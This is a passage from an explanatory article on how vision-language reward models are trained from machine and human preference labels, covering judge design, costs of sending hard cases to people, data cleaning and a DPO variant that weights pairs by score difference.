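Unlike an ordinary judge, GPT-5.2 received a correct reference answer for every prompt. These answers came from existing instruction-tuning data, so some of its accuracy may come from earlier human labels. It also scored each answer twice, once beside the others and once alone, and the team kept a pair only if the same answer scored higher both times.

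The sources of the answers also differed. Most of the machine-labelled pairs contained two answers from the same model. MM-RLHF's pairs came from several models of unequal strength, so a reward model could learn to recognise the stronger model's style instead of the better answer. The table therefore shows that a well-designed machine-labelled set can beat a careful human-labelled one, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 judged the answers better than people did.

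With more data, the reward model that learned only from GPT-5.2's labels reached 81.2% on MM-RLHF's test. MM-RLHF's own reward model scored 85% according to its makers and 82% according to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues. The MM-RLHF model was built on an older VLM, which may explain why it didn't score higher even though it learned from human labels from the same source as the test.

### Sending the hard cases to people

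If models judge easy pairs well, developers could pay people to judge only the rest. At the prices Li and colleagues list, having a model rate every prompt and sending a tenth of them to people would cost about 5.4 cents per prompt, roughly a ninth of the cost of having people rate them all.

Hu and colleagues used such a scheme to build their test. Nine model judges compared each pair of generated images or mixed image-and-text answers in both orders. The researchers dropped pairs on which at least 90% of these judgements agreed, and three professional annotators judged each of the rest. Only about half of those had a clear enough human preference to keep. The hard cases thus include many that people can't settle either, and paying for more opinions on them may not produce useful labels. The researchers didn't measure how well a VLM would learn from model labels for the easy pairs and human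 labels for the hard ones.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a similar division of labour to clean existing preference data, but with models in both roles. Their reward model checked each pair, and several larger VLMs voted on the pairs where it disagreed with the label. Adding five public datasets without cleaning lowered the reward model's overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding them after cleaning raised it to 80.5%. The five included MM-RLHF, which people labelled, as well as VLFeedback and RLAIF-V.

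People and models can also share the work on a single pair. MM-RLHF's annotators wrote short explanations of their rankings, and GPT-4o expanded them without adding new judgements. A reward model then learned from these explanations to write a critique before scoring. It ranked all the answers to a prompt correctly 57% of the time after training on the short explanations and 67% after training on the expanded ones, compared with 50% when it didn't learn to write critiques. These figures are imprecise because they come from 170 pairs and even fewer prompts.

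This reward model then helped to decide how much each human-labelled pair should count in training. Ordinary DPO uses the same $\beta$ for every pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues raised it for pairs with a large difference $\delta$ between the two answers' scores:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left(1 + w\left(1 - e^{-k\delta}\right)\right)$$

$\beta_0$ is the starting value, $w$ sets the maximum increase and $k$ sets how quickly the increase takes effect. People decide which answer is better, and the model estimates how clear the difference is. A pair with nearly equal answers keeps a value close to $\beta_0$, so a doubtful human ranking has less influence than a clear one.

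All these schemes depend on a model to recognise which cases are hard, and that model can be confidently wrong. A rule that sent people only the pairs with close scores would have missed GPT-4V's mistake about the white-framed clock. If people also checked a random sample of the pairs that seemed easy, it would at least show how often this happens.
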